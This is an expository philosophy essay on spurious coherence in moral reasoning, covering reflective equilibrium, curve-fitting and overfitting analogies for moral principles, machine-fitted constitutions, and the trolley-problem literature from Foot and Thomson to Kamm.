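# Spurious coherence in moral reasoning: fitted principles and after-the-fact justifications

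## Reflective equilibrium and the worry about cheap coherence

Moral philosophers usually defend a general principle by showing that it agrees with people's judgments about particular cases. When the principle and the judgments disagree, they change one or the other until the two fit. The American political philosopher John Rawls called the resulting state reflective equilibrium. *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the method as dominant in moral and political philosophy. An old doubt about the method is whether this fit is evidence that the beliefs are true. Some coherence among moral beliefs is spurious, meaning that it comes from the way someone fitted the beliefs together and would have appeared whether or not they were true.

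Suppose a reasoner starts with three verdicts. A surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. A sheriff may not hang an innocent man to stop a riot that would kill several people. The pilot of a falling plane may steer away from a crowded street towards a quieter one, although the crash will kill someone there. The reasoner proposes that nobody may ever kill one person to save several. This principle matches the first two verdicts but not the third, so the reasoner adds an exception for people who redirect an existing danger, and the principle then matches all three.

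In one way, the view seems better supported now that the reasoner has added the exception. The exception removes a conflict, and it may mark something that matters, since the pilot did not create the danger. But the reasoner has learned nothing new about surgeons, sheriffs or pilots. Had its third verdict gone the other way, the original principle would have fitted all three verdicts, so the reasoner would have ended up with a matching principle either way.

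### How the method works

The pattern of adjustment comes from the philosophy of logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inductive inference, which is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. He answered that rules and particular inferences are justified by agreeing with each other. People amend a rule when it yields an inference they will not accept, and they reject an inference when it breaks a rule they will not amend. Goodman acknowledged that this justification is circular but thought the circularity harmless.

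In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) had already tried something similar for morality, though the adjustment ran mostly in one direction. He begins with "competent judges": people of ordinary intelligence who know the relevant facts, reason with an open mind and can imagine other people's interests as their own. He defines them by these traits and never by their moral conclusions, because otherwise citing their agreement in favour of a principle would be circular. Only some of their judgments count. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have looked into the facts and heard the parties, and must feel sure. Other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, since Rawls at this point excluded all hypothetical cases, which would include those of the surgeon, the sheriff and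 the pilot. The judge must also not have reached the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

The philosopher then looks for an "explication" of these judgments, meaning a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases and reach the same verdict on each. Matching the judgments is only the first of four grounds Rawls gives for accepting the principles. Competent judges should also accept them after open discussion, and the principles should settle hard cases, including new ones. Finally, when the principles conflict with a considered judgment, people should sometimes conclude that the judgment was mistaken.

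Rawls was aware in 1951 that principles can be made to fit judgments too easily. He excluded verdicts that come from applying principles because judgments cannot fairly test a principle that helped produce them. He asked for simplicity because "nothing is gained if we require a separate principle for each case". He compared the demand about new cases to the demand that a scientific theory predict facts nobody yet knows. The exception for the pilot has so far met none of these tests, and it covers only the case that prompted it.

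Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book that first appeared in 1971, put revision in both directions at the centre. In outline the steps are these:

1. Collect considered judgments, the ones people make in conditions that favour getting it right: informed, calm and disinterested. Leave out any that they make hesitantly, or while frightened, or with something to gain.
2. Formulate principles that would yield those judgments. Rawls derives his from the "original position", an imagined choice of principles by people who do not know their own place in society.
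3. Compare the two and note where they disagree.
4. At each disagreement, change either the principles (for Rawls, by redescribing the original position) or the judgment. Even the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust is only a "provisional fixed point".
5. Go back and forth until principles and judgments coincide. A new case or argument may upset the result later.

The reasoner in the pilot example took the fourth step once and changed the principle, though it could equally have dropped the verdict. Rawls gives no rule for choosing between the two and leaves the choice to what the person can affirm on reflection.

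Rawls also distinguishes two states a person might reach this way. Narrow reflective equilibrium fits principles to a person's existing case judgments, with only minor corrections to the judgments. Wide reflective equilibrium also takes into account rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories, such as theories of persons or of society. Norman Daniels insisted that these background theories must have some independent support. Rawls thinks only the wide kind matters to moral philosophy, and doubts that anyone ever fully reaches it. In his own book, he compares his principles with a few familiar rivals and claims only to move closer to it.

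### What the fit is meant to deliver

Defenders of the method disagree about what a person gains by reaching equilibrium. One candidate is understanding. Rawls at first describes moral theory as an attempt to characterise our sense of justice, and compares it with the linguist's attempt to characterise a speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can recognise a well-formed sentence without being able to state the rules, and the rules linguists find are far more elaborate than anything in ordinary grammatical knowledge. Rawls expects the same in ethics. If he is right, a principle's complexity alone does not show that someone has tailored it to the verdicts.

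Another candidate is justification. Rawls holds that a conception of justice is justified by "the mutual support of many considerations", not by a self-evident foundation. T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's firmest defenders, is more guarded. As Knight reports, Scanlon thinks we can grant that a person has searched conscientiously for equilibrium and still deny that the person is justified in accepting the resulting principles. To judge whether they are justified, we have to look at the decisions they made along the way.

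The most ambitious candidate is objective moral truth. David Brink argues that the method can supply evidence of it, and Daniels has more tentatively suggested the same. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, poses a dilemma for all these defenders. If the goal is only to describe our moral sensibility, most people who work on ethics would be indignant to hear that this is all they are doing. If the description is a step towards finding out what is right, doubts about whether moral inquiry can succeed return at the next step, and the method offers no special answer to them.

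How serious cheap coherence is depends on what one takes moral truth to be. A realist holds that moral facts don't depend on what anyone concludes on reflection, so a person could reach a perfect equilibrium and still be wrong. The question is then whether reaching equilibrium makes a person more likely to be right. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief tracks how credible the belief is. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the extreme example of someone whose considered judgment is that morality requires killing at random. McPherson adds a person who is confident that pain is bad except on a future Tuesday. Each of them could make the rest of their beliefs coherent and keep that one. Knight replies that a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism can also follow scientific procedure and reach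 unreasonable findings, and nobody takes this to discredit science. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but the creationist has to explain away the fossils, and it is less clear what evidence plays that role in ethics.

A constructivist holds that the outcome of the right kind of reflection settles what the moral truth is, so there is no further truth for that outcome to miss. Rawls holds this view about justice. On his contract view, the principles that people would choose in the original position determine the moral facts, and the choosers even decide how simple or complex those facts are. The constructivist's worry is that a reasoner may have stopped at the first thing that fits and mistaken it for the outcome of the right kind of reflection. There may also be no single outcome. McPherson argues that the order in which a person meets the arguments can change where the person ends up,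 and Knight cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which order and framing influenced professional philosophers' moral judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise helped. Rawls conceded that the starting judgments and the course of reflection might both affect where a person ends up, and declined to speculate further. If almost any starting point leads to some equilibrium, constructivism implies too many moral truths, and a realist cannot treat reaching equilibrium as enough evidence of having found the truth.

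### The charge as an argument

The realist's version of the worry has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable enough reasoner can make any starting verdicts cohere, by finding principles that fit them or reasons that support them.
2. What a reasoner can have whatever the truth is, is no evidence of the truth.
3. So the coherence of a capable reasoner's moral beliefs is no evidence that they are true.

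The second premise is too strong. A skilled forger can produce anyone's signature, but a signature is still some evidence of who signed, because most people who could forge one do not. Coherence stops being evidence when the reasoner *would* have reached it whatever the truth, since evidence for a claim has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. So the charge holds against a reasoner who accepts any patch that restores the fit. It is weaker against one who sometimes looks for a patch, finds only arbitrary ones, and gives up the principle or the verdict instead. But both reasoners may present exactly the same finished view, so other people may not be able to tell which kind of reasoner produced it.

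The first premise is open to dispute as well. Consistency rules something out, because a reasoner with two inconsistent verdicts about the same case must drop one. Limits on the principles rule out more. Rawls assumes an upper bound on their complexity, which he thinks leaves an effectively finite class of reasonable alternatives. With finitely many principles and enough cases, most combinations of verdicts will match none of the principles. Wide equilibrium adds further demands. Knight defends the method on the ground that someone whose beliefs cover a few cases, contradict each other and have never been tested against a rival argument is typically less credible than someone who has worked through the method.

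An older defence restricts which verdicts count. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil answered R. M. Hare's and Peter Singer's complaints of subjectivism by pointing out that Rawls admits only judgments on which competent judges agree. This stops a reasoner from starting with convenient verdicts, but it does not make it any harder to fit principles to the agreed verdicts.

This conclusion leaves the verdicts with whatever support they had before anyone systematised them, so the reasoner may be right about the pilot. The principle may also still help us understand the verdicts, provided it is shorter than the list of verdicts it covers. A principle with one exception for each awkward case doesn't help, because it only repeats the list.

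### Two routes, and what machines change

A reasoner can get spurious coherence by fitting principles or by inventing justifications. In fitting, the reasoner keeps the verdicts and adjusts the principle to match them. The danger is a gerrymandered principle, or in statistical terms an overfitted one, which captures the chosen verdicts but has no other rationale. All of this can happen openly, where anyone can read the exception for the pilot and ask what it is for.

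After-the-fact justifications are harder to detect than fitted principles. In rationalization, the reasoner reaches a verdict because of something like disgust, loyalty or habit, then gives reasons that had no part in producing it. Those reasons may be simple and even correct, and the finished argument doesn't show that they came after the verdict. Rawls's early account deliberately set aside the question of how judgments are produced. He wrote that an explication is not a theory of what actually caused the judgments, and that it succeeds if its principles *could* have produced them. This is a sensible rule for someone looking for justifiable principles, but it means that even a perfect explication is no evidence that anyone ever reasoned that way.

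Rawls warned in 1951 that there is no mechanical method for discovering principles and that finding a successful explication would take some ingenuity. This difficulty mattered because success in systematising a large body of judgments is informative when most attempts fail.

Software now routinely fits principles to recorded choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a pipeline that starts from a record of choices between pairs of texts, which need not be moral choices. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices. The program then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests those against the record and discards the ones that perform poorly. The score of the remaining list, or "constitution", is the percentage of the original choices that a model reproduces when it follows the list. This is close to Rawls's standard for an explication, except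 that a model applies the principles instead of a competent person.

The recorded choices never change in this process, so it resembles only the narrowest kind of reflective equilibrium. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) argues more generally that optimization seeks a solution under an objective someone has already specified, while reflective equilibrium involves substantive revision of both principles and judgments. A process could conceivably imitate reflective equilibrium more fully. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes the wide method, which includes background theories, as a way to think about aligning language models.

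Machine-fitted principles are still fairly loose. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed list of principles once with a language model as judge and once by majority vote, and the two methods agreed 73% of the time. Constitutions from different models also agreed 73% of the time, and constitutions from the same model 81%. So the first premise is not yet literally true of short lists like these. But the disagreement also means that one set of choices can yield several rival constitutions, and that much of the variation appears even when the model stays the same. Some researchers expect coherence in machines to count for more than the charge allows. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links it, in theory and in experiments, with greater accuracy.

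Speed matters here mainly because it allows more selection. A philosopher who tries four principles in a career will probably mention the three that failed, but a program can try thousands in an afternoon and report only the one that best fits a set of verdicts. It can do the same for the opposite verdicts the next day. In both cases the reader sees a principle that fits well, but cannot tell from the fit how many others the program rejected.

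## How a principle can be fitted to any set of verdicts

Overfitting happens when someone fits a theory so closely to data that it captures the errors in the data and predicts new cases worse. Scientists have worried about this for decades, and a few philosophers now ask whether moral principles have the same problem. In this analogy, verdicts about cases are the data points, and a principle is the curve through them. The analogy is imperfect, but it explains how a perfect fit can be a bad sign and lets us estimate roughly how easy a fit is to get.

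### Curves, noise and parameters

In *Biting Bullets*, the philosopher Daniel Greco imagines a biologist who wants to predict a plant's growth from sunlight, water and soil nutrients. Her hundred measurements reflect both the regular way growth depends on these factors (the signal) and slips and accidents (the noise). She can pick a formula with a few parameters, which are numbers she adjusts to bring it close to her measurements, or one with a hundred, which can match every measurement exactly. The formula with a hundred parameters fits her measurements better but predicts the next plant's growth less accurately, because she has fitted it to the noise as well as the signal.

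*Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson, 2023) points out that someone with *n* measurements can always find a polynomial with *n* coefficients that fits them all. Some of the measurements are wrong, so the curve is wrong there too, and it will almost certainly miss the next few points. A polynomial with more coefficients will fit the new points as well as the old, but will then miss the ones after that. The successive curves may swing more and more wildly and never settle on the right one.

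How much is a better fit worth, then? The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober answered in 1994 with a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Take a family of curves with *k* adjustable parameters and find the member that makes the data most probable. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood. Under fairly general conditions,

estimated predictive accuracy ≈ log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − *k*

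Adding a parameter to a family never makes its best fit worse, so someone who looks only at fit will always add another. Akaike's formula subtracts the number of parameters from the log-likelihood of the best fit, so a new parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. (Forster and Sober divide both terms by the number of observations, which doesn't change the ranking.) The penalty per parameter stays the same however many data there are, while the gain in fit from capturing a real pattern grows with each observation. A complicated family that captures a real pattern can therefore score best once there are enough data.

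The theorem concerns how accurately a model predicts new observations, and it assumes that these come from the same source as the old ones. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, a model fitted to its readings will predict future readings very well but overestimate people's weights. Similarly, if people's moral errors follow a pattern, a principle could predict their future verdicts and still be wrong about morality.

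### Twelve verdicts and a million principles

Suppose someone will die in every case we consider, and only five things about a case can matter: whether the agent acts rather than stands by, whether the agent intends the death, whether the victim consented, whether the agent created the danger, and whether more people survive as a result. Each has a yes or no answer, so there are 2^5 = 32 kinds of case. A principle is any rule that classifies each of the 32 kinds as permissible or wrong.

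If a reasoner has judged twelve of the kinds of case and has no view yet about the other twenty, 2^20 principles, or 1,048,576, match all twelve verdicts. For each unjudged kind, half of those principles make the act wrong and half make it permissible. So if all we know about a principle is that it fits the twelve verdicts, its verdict on a new kind of case is no more reliable than a coin toss.

A principle is much less likely to fit by luck if the reasoner accepts only simple ones. Just 12 principles use at most one feature. Two of these ignore the features and make everything permissible or everything wrong. Each feature adds two more, one that makes an act wrong when the feature is present and one that makes it wrong when the feature is absent. Suppose a coin toss decided each verdict. Any given principle would match all twelve verdicts with probability 1 in 4,096, so the chance that at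 least one of the 12 simple principles fits is at most 12/4,096, or about 0.3%. If a simple principle does fit a reasoner's actual verdicts, luck is therefore a poor explanation.

That protection disappears quickly as the reasoner allows more features:

| Features a principle may use | Number of principles | Average number that fit twelve random verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| At most one | 12 | 0.003 |
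| At most two | 112 | 0.03 |
| At most three | 2,292 | 0.6 |
| At most four | 325,262 | 79 |
| All five | 4,294,967,296 | 1,048,576 |

Real moral cases have far more than five features, and a reasoner can choose which ones to mention. With fifty candidate features, an average of about three principles that use at most two features will fit a set of twelve random verdicts. So even a short principle can come from a search so wide that some principle was likely to fit.

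Errors in the verdicts make a perfect fit even less attractive. If each of the twelve verdicts has an independent 10% chance of being mistaken, the probability that all are correct is 0.9^12, or 28%. A principle that fits all twelve therefore has a 72% chance of fitting at least one mistaken verdict.

The damage done by a wrong verdict depends on how broadly the reasoner words the exception that accommodates it. Suppose the true principle uses one feature and one of the twelve verdicts is wrong. An exception that mentions all five features covers only that kind of case and leaves the other 31 alone. An exception that mentions only two features sounds more like a principle, but it covers eight kinds of case and may spread the mistake to seven more.

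### When intuitions contain errors

In *Why Health Is Not Special*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) applies this reasoning to ethics, treating reflective equilibrium as a kind of curve-fitting. He says that besides intuitions and principles, the reasoner needs an estimate of how intuitions go wrong and a "prior" for each principle, which is how probable it seemed before anyone consulted intuitions about cases. The reasoner multiplies each principle's prior by the probability of the intuitions if that principle were true, and prefers the principle with the highest product. Hanson concludes that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer.

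In the example with 32 kinds of case, suppose a one-feature principle misses one verdict out of twelve and a two-feature principle fits them all. Suppose also that the reasoner thinks the true principle is as likely to be among the 12 that use at most one feature as among the 100 that use exactly two. Each of the 12 then starts out about eight times as probable as each of the 100. If verdicts are wrong 1% of the time, the perfect fit multiplies the odds in favor of the two-feature principle by 99, which makes it about twelve times as probable as the simpler one. At a 10% error rate, the fit multiplies the odds by 9, and the two principles are about equally probable. At 30%, it multiplies them by only 2.3, and the simpler principle remains more than three times as probable.

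Noise gives more weight to whatever preference for simplicity the reasoner already had, but it does not favour simplicity on its own. If all 4.3 billion principles started out equally probable, the perfect fit would win at any error rate below 50%. Differences over the priors, or over how often intuitions fail, also help to explain how people with similar intuitions can end up in quite different equilibria, as Hanson notes.

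Hanson rejects the belief that health care needs its own moral rules. He argues that people evolved to care for the sick partly to show loyalty to allies, and that they don't realise this. If so, intuitions about health care are especially error-prone, and we should fit principles to our intuitions about other matters and then apply those principles to health care. He says that distrusting intuitions "might, but need not" lead us to something as simple as utilitarianism. The evolutionary explanation is largely his own, and he admits that no account of the subject is widely accepted, but the argument about curve-fitting does not depend on that explanation.

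In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Michael Huemer (2008) also argues that errors in intuition should lead to large revisions of common-sense morality, but he focuses on bias instead of noise. Biases push intuitions in predictable directions. We would expect evolution to favour intuitions that help us reproduce, and upbringing to favour the practices of our own society. Huemer concludes that we can often tell which intuitions to distrust without first knowing the moral truth. He would discount those and look for a large body of the remaining intuitions that fit together.

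This is not a general preference for simple principles. Huemer warns that people accept sweeping generalisations because they think only of typical cases. He most trusts abstract intuitions that are formal, meaning that they constrain a moral theory without implying that anything is good or bad. One example is the intuition that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both.

Even a formal constraint this thin can rule something out. Suppose one act would lower Ann's welfare by one unit and raise Ben's by two, while another would lower Ben's by one and raise Ann's by two. Many people think it can be wrong to harm one person for a slightly greater benefit to another, and on that view each act might be wrong. Together, the acts leave Ann and Ben each one unit better off. Someone who holds the view must give up the constraint, condemn a pair of acts that benefits everyone,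 or redefine the forbidden kind of harm so that the second act no longer counts once the agent has done the first. Huemer leaves open which reply is best. The redefinition may have a good rationale, or it may be an exception devised to fit this case.

### Error-fragile methods and Kant on marriage

Philosophers commonly abandon or amend a general theory as soon as it conflicts with a widely shared verdict about one imagined case. Williamson calls this method error-fragile, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, because one mistaken verdict can lead the whole field to permanently reject a true theory. He accepts that philosophers' verdicts mostly match those of other people. He therefore worries about heuristics, the quick and mostly unconscious rules of thumb that lead nearly everyone to the same wrong answer, rather than about one philosopher's unusual verdicts. A branch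 of philosophy may have scores of standard cases, and it would be rash to assume that every verdict on them is right.

Flexibility makes this worse, because users of a theory that can fit any verdict get no warning when one is bad. In a less flexible theory, the bad verdict would be an anomaly that someone might investigate. Williamson's main example is the long effort to define knowledge. Each time someone found a counterexample to a definition, philosophers added a clause. He compares this to ancient astronomers adding another circle to a planet's path whenever observations disagreed with their theory.

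In *Moral Overfitting*, Audrey Powers applies the charge of overfitting to ethics. Powers thinks of much moral theory as building models. A model takes in descriptive facts about a case and predicts what is right or wrong. Powers's example is Kant, who held that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. This formula makes no distinction between men and women, yet Kant accepted the husband's superiority to the wife in marriage, as most people around him did. Adding a clause about the superiority of husbands would make the formula fit that verdict. Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way.

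According to Powers, overfitted models have four faults, and the extra clause illustrates each. It is ad hoc, since nothing in the idea of humanity as an end suggests it. A theorist willing to add such clauses could model anything, so the fit reveals no real connection between the facts of the marriage and its permissibility. The clause leads to bad predictions in other cases, because it would also excuse unequal pay and exclusion from public life. And it hides the faulty verdict that prompted it, which a stricter model would have exposed.

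Whether the amended model has the third fault depends on what it is supposed to predict. Most of Kant's neighbours would probably have accepted those other inequalities too, so the model could have predicted their verdicts very well, perhaps better than the original formula. It gets morality wrong because the verdicts shared a bias, as with the bathroom scale. The example therefore fits the broad complaint about uncritical accommodation better than it fits the statistical idea of random noise. A principle like this could pass a test on new verdicts from the same society.

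### Simplicity depends on vocabulary

All these arguments require a way to distinguish simple principles from complicated ones. Williamson concedes that counting parameters, the obvious method, is only a rough guide. A wave with three adjustable parameters can fit all sorts of data if its peaks are close enough together, but scientists would still prefer a cubic curve with four parameters unless they had reason to expect waves. Mathematicians can even encode any number of parameters in a single real number.

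Goodman gave the classic example of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People who expect the next ones to be green therefore have the same evidence as people who expect them to be grue, but they disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before the date. The date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself make it more artificial than "green", because if we start with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, we need a date to define "green".

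The same thing can happen with the 32 kinds of case. A reasoner could call a death "mismatched" if the agent intended it or the victim consented, but not both. Anyone who knows whether a death was intended and whether it was mismatched can work out whether the victim consented, so the reasoner can replace "consented" with "mismatched" and still describe all the same cases. The principle that an act is wrong exactly when the death is mismatched then needs one feature instead of two. There are still 12 principles with at most one feature, but it is a different set of 12. The 0.3% figure is therefore meaningful only if the reasoner fixed the vocabulary before looking at the verdicts.

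Goodman's answer was to rely on "entrenched" words, those that people have long used to make successful predictions. This works quite well for emeralds but is less reassuring in ethics. "Husband" and "wife" are as entrenched as any words we have, so the test would not rule out a principle that arbitrarily gives husbands and wives different rights.

Specialists also disagree about what counts as an extra parameter. Kit Fine, whose theory of meaning Williamson accuses of overfitting, suggests that one of its components is a constant, like the speed of light, and so should not count as a parameter. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson answers that a theorist can still adjust an unknown constant, since different guesses about it will suit different data. A moral philosopher could make Fine's reply about the line between killing and letting die.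 Perhaps that line is fixed, but as long as we have to guess where it is, we can choose the guess that suits our verdicts.

Consequentializing, a common technique in moral philosophy, openly uses this freedom to restate a moral view as an instruction to bring about the best available outcome. For example, to fit the verdict that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, a consequentializer counts the killing as part of the outcome and ranks the outcome in which one patient is murdered below the one in which five die of organ failure. On this ranking, the surgeon brings about the best available outcome by refusing to kill.

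Other verdicts need a more elaborate ranking, such as the verdict that a person may not kill even to prevent two killings by other people. If everyone shares one ranking on which killings are bad, two killings will usually rank below one. So the consequentializer gives each agent a separate ranking, on which killings by that agent come near the bottom. James Dreier defended such rankings in 1993.

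If we can rank outcomes freely enough, we can make "do what is best" fit almost any set of verdicts, including those of each of the 1,048,576 principles that match the twelve. But no ranking can represent a view on which all of a person's options are sometimes wrong, because at least one option must come out top. Requiring all agents to share a ranking rules out many more views, as Campbell Brown stressed in 2011. Defenders of the technique have a serious motive. They find it hard to believe that morality could ever require us to make things worse, and they want to reconcile that thought with ordinary verdicts. But "do what is best" sounds simple only because the ranking now contains the complications. Whether the restated view is any better supported depends on whether there is some reason, apart from the verdicts, to rank outcomes that way.

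### In defence of complicated principles

Morality may just be complicated. Rawls expected it to be when he compared moral principles to the rules of grammar. Williamson replies that scientists in any field could say the same when accused of overfitting. They could, but that doesn't show they would be wrong. Akaike's formula gives a better test than either remark because it allows a theory to be more complex when there is more evidence. An exception that accounts for thirty independent verdicts is much better supported than one that accounts only for the verdict that prompted it.

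Williamson himself says that adding a parameter is sometimes progress. Around 1960 Saul Kripke added one to the models logicians used for "possibly" and "necessarily", so that a sentence could be true in one possible world and false in another. It solved the original problem and also proved useful in linguistics, computer science and economics. A moral exception could be justified similarly if it made sense of cases that nobody had in mind when proposing it.

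Powers would give simplicity less weight than Akaike's formula does, using it only to break ties between models that are equal in every other relevant respect. On this view, a more complex moral model may explain more or cover more cases, and nobody knows how to weigh that against its complexity. The caution is reasonable, but a tiebreaker does little to prevent overfitting, because a principle with one more exception usually fits the verdicts better than its simpler rival, so the two don't tie. Powers therefore relies mainly on screening the cases, and proposes that we be more willing to revise a model for cases that a simple rule can generate, such as "harm one person to save many", than for some of the more elaborate trolley problems. This helps, though whether a rule counts as simple again depends on the vocabulary used to state it.

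Other philosophers doubt that Williamson has correctly identified the source of the problem. Readers debated his book in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025), whose title refers to his willingness to accept a theory's unwelcome consequences. One commenter, writing about language, grants that speakers make isolated slips but thinks that a theory should explain robust patterns in how people use words, and that Williamson is too quick to call such patterns mistakes. The commenter is less sure that this holds in metaphysics, where it is harder to replicate judgments with people who have no stake in the theory. Ethics probably falls in between, because many moral verdicts are easy to replicate but the people who give them often have a stake in the answer.

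Dismissing verdicts can make a principle fit as easily as adding exceptions can. With random verdicts, the chance that a principle with at most one feature fits all twelve was 0.3%. If the reasoner may dismiss any two verdicts as errors, that chance can rise to 23%. Williamson sees this danger in some philosophers' suggestion that knowledge really is justified true belief and that the famous counterexamples only reveal a faulty heuristic. He asks them to name the heuristic, show independently that people use it, show that it produces the verdicts in question, and explain why "know" would still refer to justified true belief when people use the word differently. He knows of no promising attempt to do this. A moral philosopher who dismisses an awkward verdict should similarly explain how people came to be wrong about it.

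A moral reasoner can also admit ignorance. Another commenter on Leiter Reports imagines a geometer who doubts one of Euclid's axioms but knows of no alternative to his system. She can wait for someone to work out another geometry instead of accepting Euclid's system or patching it. A moral reasoner with one simple principle that seems clearly false in some cases, and several patched ones that seem arbitrary, can also wait, at least until a decision is due.

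### Exact fits that still predict

Machine learning has complicated the textbook warning. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, so they were flexible enough to fit anything. Yet the same kinds of network classified new pictures well when trained on the correct labels.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model gains parameters, its errors on new data first fall and then rise, as textbooks predict, peaking around the point where the model can just fit its training data exactly. With more parameters, the errors can fall again. Peter Bartlett and colleagues (2020) worked out when an exact fit to noisy data does little harm in linear regression, a simple statistical method, and called this benign overfitting. When parameters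 far outnumber data points, many settings of the parameters fit perfectly. If one chooses the setting with the smallest coefficients, and the data have the right structure, the noise is spread thinly over many directions that barely affect new predictions.

Later work has mostly fitted these results into the old theory they seemed to overturn. Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argued in 2023 that, for several standard methods, the second descent comes from a misleading way of counting parameters. When they measured how many parameters a model effectively uses on new examples, they recovered the familiar curve. In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that a good learning method can allow a huge range of solutions as long as it softly favours simpler ones that fit the data. Even a polynomial with far too many coefficients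 can work well if the fitting procedure penalises the higher-order terms more heavily.

The same is true of the 1,048,576 principles. They split evenly on every new case only if the reasoner treats them all alike. A reasoner who prefers the ones closest to a simple rule can match all twelve verdicts, mistakes included, and still do well on the other twenty kinds of case. To do this, the reasoner makes each exception cover only the case that required it. Such an exception doesn't affect the verdicts on other cases, but it explains nothing, and the reasoner's verdict on that case is still wrong.

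Williamson says much the same about the networks themselves. They learn from vast and mostly accurate data, and researchers judge them by their predictions, whereas philosophers want to understand why something is true. A network trained on people's answers to thought experiments might well predict their answers to new ones, but its predictions would not show which of those answers are mistaken. He is right about that. A network trained on the verdicts of Kant's neighbours, for example, would probably have reproduced their approval of unequal marriages. But the networks undermine any simple rule against having many parameters. A moral theory with many exceptions may still be a good guide to new cases, provided its author had a sound reason for choosing those exceptions over others that would have fitted equally well.

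## Trolley cases and Kamm's intricate principles

Moral philosophers have spent more than fifty years building principles to fit their verdicts about runaway trolleys. They usually published the failed principles along with the revisions, so we can trace how a principle became intricate and check whether each new clause had any support besides the awkward case that prompted it.

### From Foot's driver to the Loop

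The British philosopher Philippa Foot started this work in 1967, in an article on abortion that also contained versions of the pilot and sheriff cases. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram, which later writers turned into a trolley. Five people are on the track ahead, and the driver can save them only by steering onto a side track, where the tram will kill one person. Most people think the driver may steer onto the side track, but that the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, under which it is wrong to intend harm, even as a means to a greater good, but sometimes permissible to cause harm that we only foresee. The surgeon needs the patient's body to save the five, while the driver's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty.

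As Kamm recounts in *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013), Foot rejected this explanation because of another case, in which doctors can save five patients with a gas that will kill someone nearby whom they cannot move. They would not intend that death, yet it seems wrong to use the gas. Foot instead proposed that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save. The surgeon and the doctors must let five die because they could save them only by killing. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill fewer.

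The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976 and later found a case that Foot's repair does not fit. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) describes this case, Bystander, in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by must either let five people die or kill one by throwing a switch. Thomson thought it permissible for him to throw it. If so, killing one is not always worse than letting five die, and Foot's principle no longer explains why the surgeon acts wrongly.

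Thomson considered but rejected the explanation that the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses his victim. Her test for using someone was whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished beforehand. Only the bystander could. But in her Loop case, the side track leads back to the five, so a diverted trolley would kill them from the other direction unless the body of a heavy person on the side track stopped it. The bystander now needs that person just as the surgeon needs his patient. Thomson still thought the bystander may turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference.

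She replaced it with a "distributive exemption", which lets us make something that already threatens many people threaten fewer instead. Footbridge, a case from her 1976 article, shows that this permits too much. Someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Everyone Thomson asked thought this would be wrong, although it too makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five. She therefore added that the means must not infringe the victim's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if the trolley then misses him, but turning a trolley onto a track does not.

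Thomson added clauses to handle more cases. Wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights, but it would be wrong to make the man fall by wobbling the one he is leaning on. Thomson replied that the means include everything the agent has to bring about by wobbling, which includes the fall. Other people were sure that the bystander may use the victim's nail file to work the switch, so she restricted the condition to important rights. These clauses are not arbitrary, since we already believe that people have a right not to be shoved off bridges and that a nail file matters less. The exemption itself has weaker support. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why only these cases should be exempt, and she recommended the exemption mainly because it matched the verdicts.

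### Kamm's two principles

Frances Kamm has taken this kind of inquiry further than anyone, especially in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) and *The Trolley Problem Mysteries* (2015). *Off Her Trolley?* (Norcross 2008), a hostile review, quotes her instructions. She tells readers to consider as many of their own judgments about cases as they need, and not to dismiss any as errors just because they conflict with a simple principle. They should look for a different principle that accounts for all the judgments and "be prepared to be surprised" by it. Once a principle fits, Kamm asks whether it expresses some morally significant idea. She thinks one person can accomplish more this way than a survey can.

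Under Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, roughly, we may harm an innocent person if the greater good we achieve leads to the harm. We may not if the harm comes directly from something that merely helps to cause the good, or if the harm itself helps to cause the good. Kamm imagines five people on a turntable in a trolley's path. We can turn it to move them to safety, but their weight will then set off a rockslide that kills someone else. She thinks we may turn it, because the death results from the five being safe.

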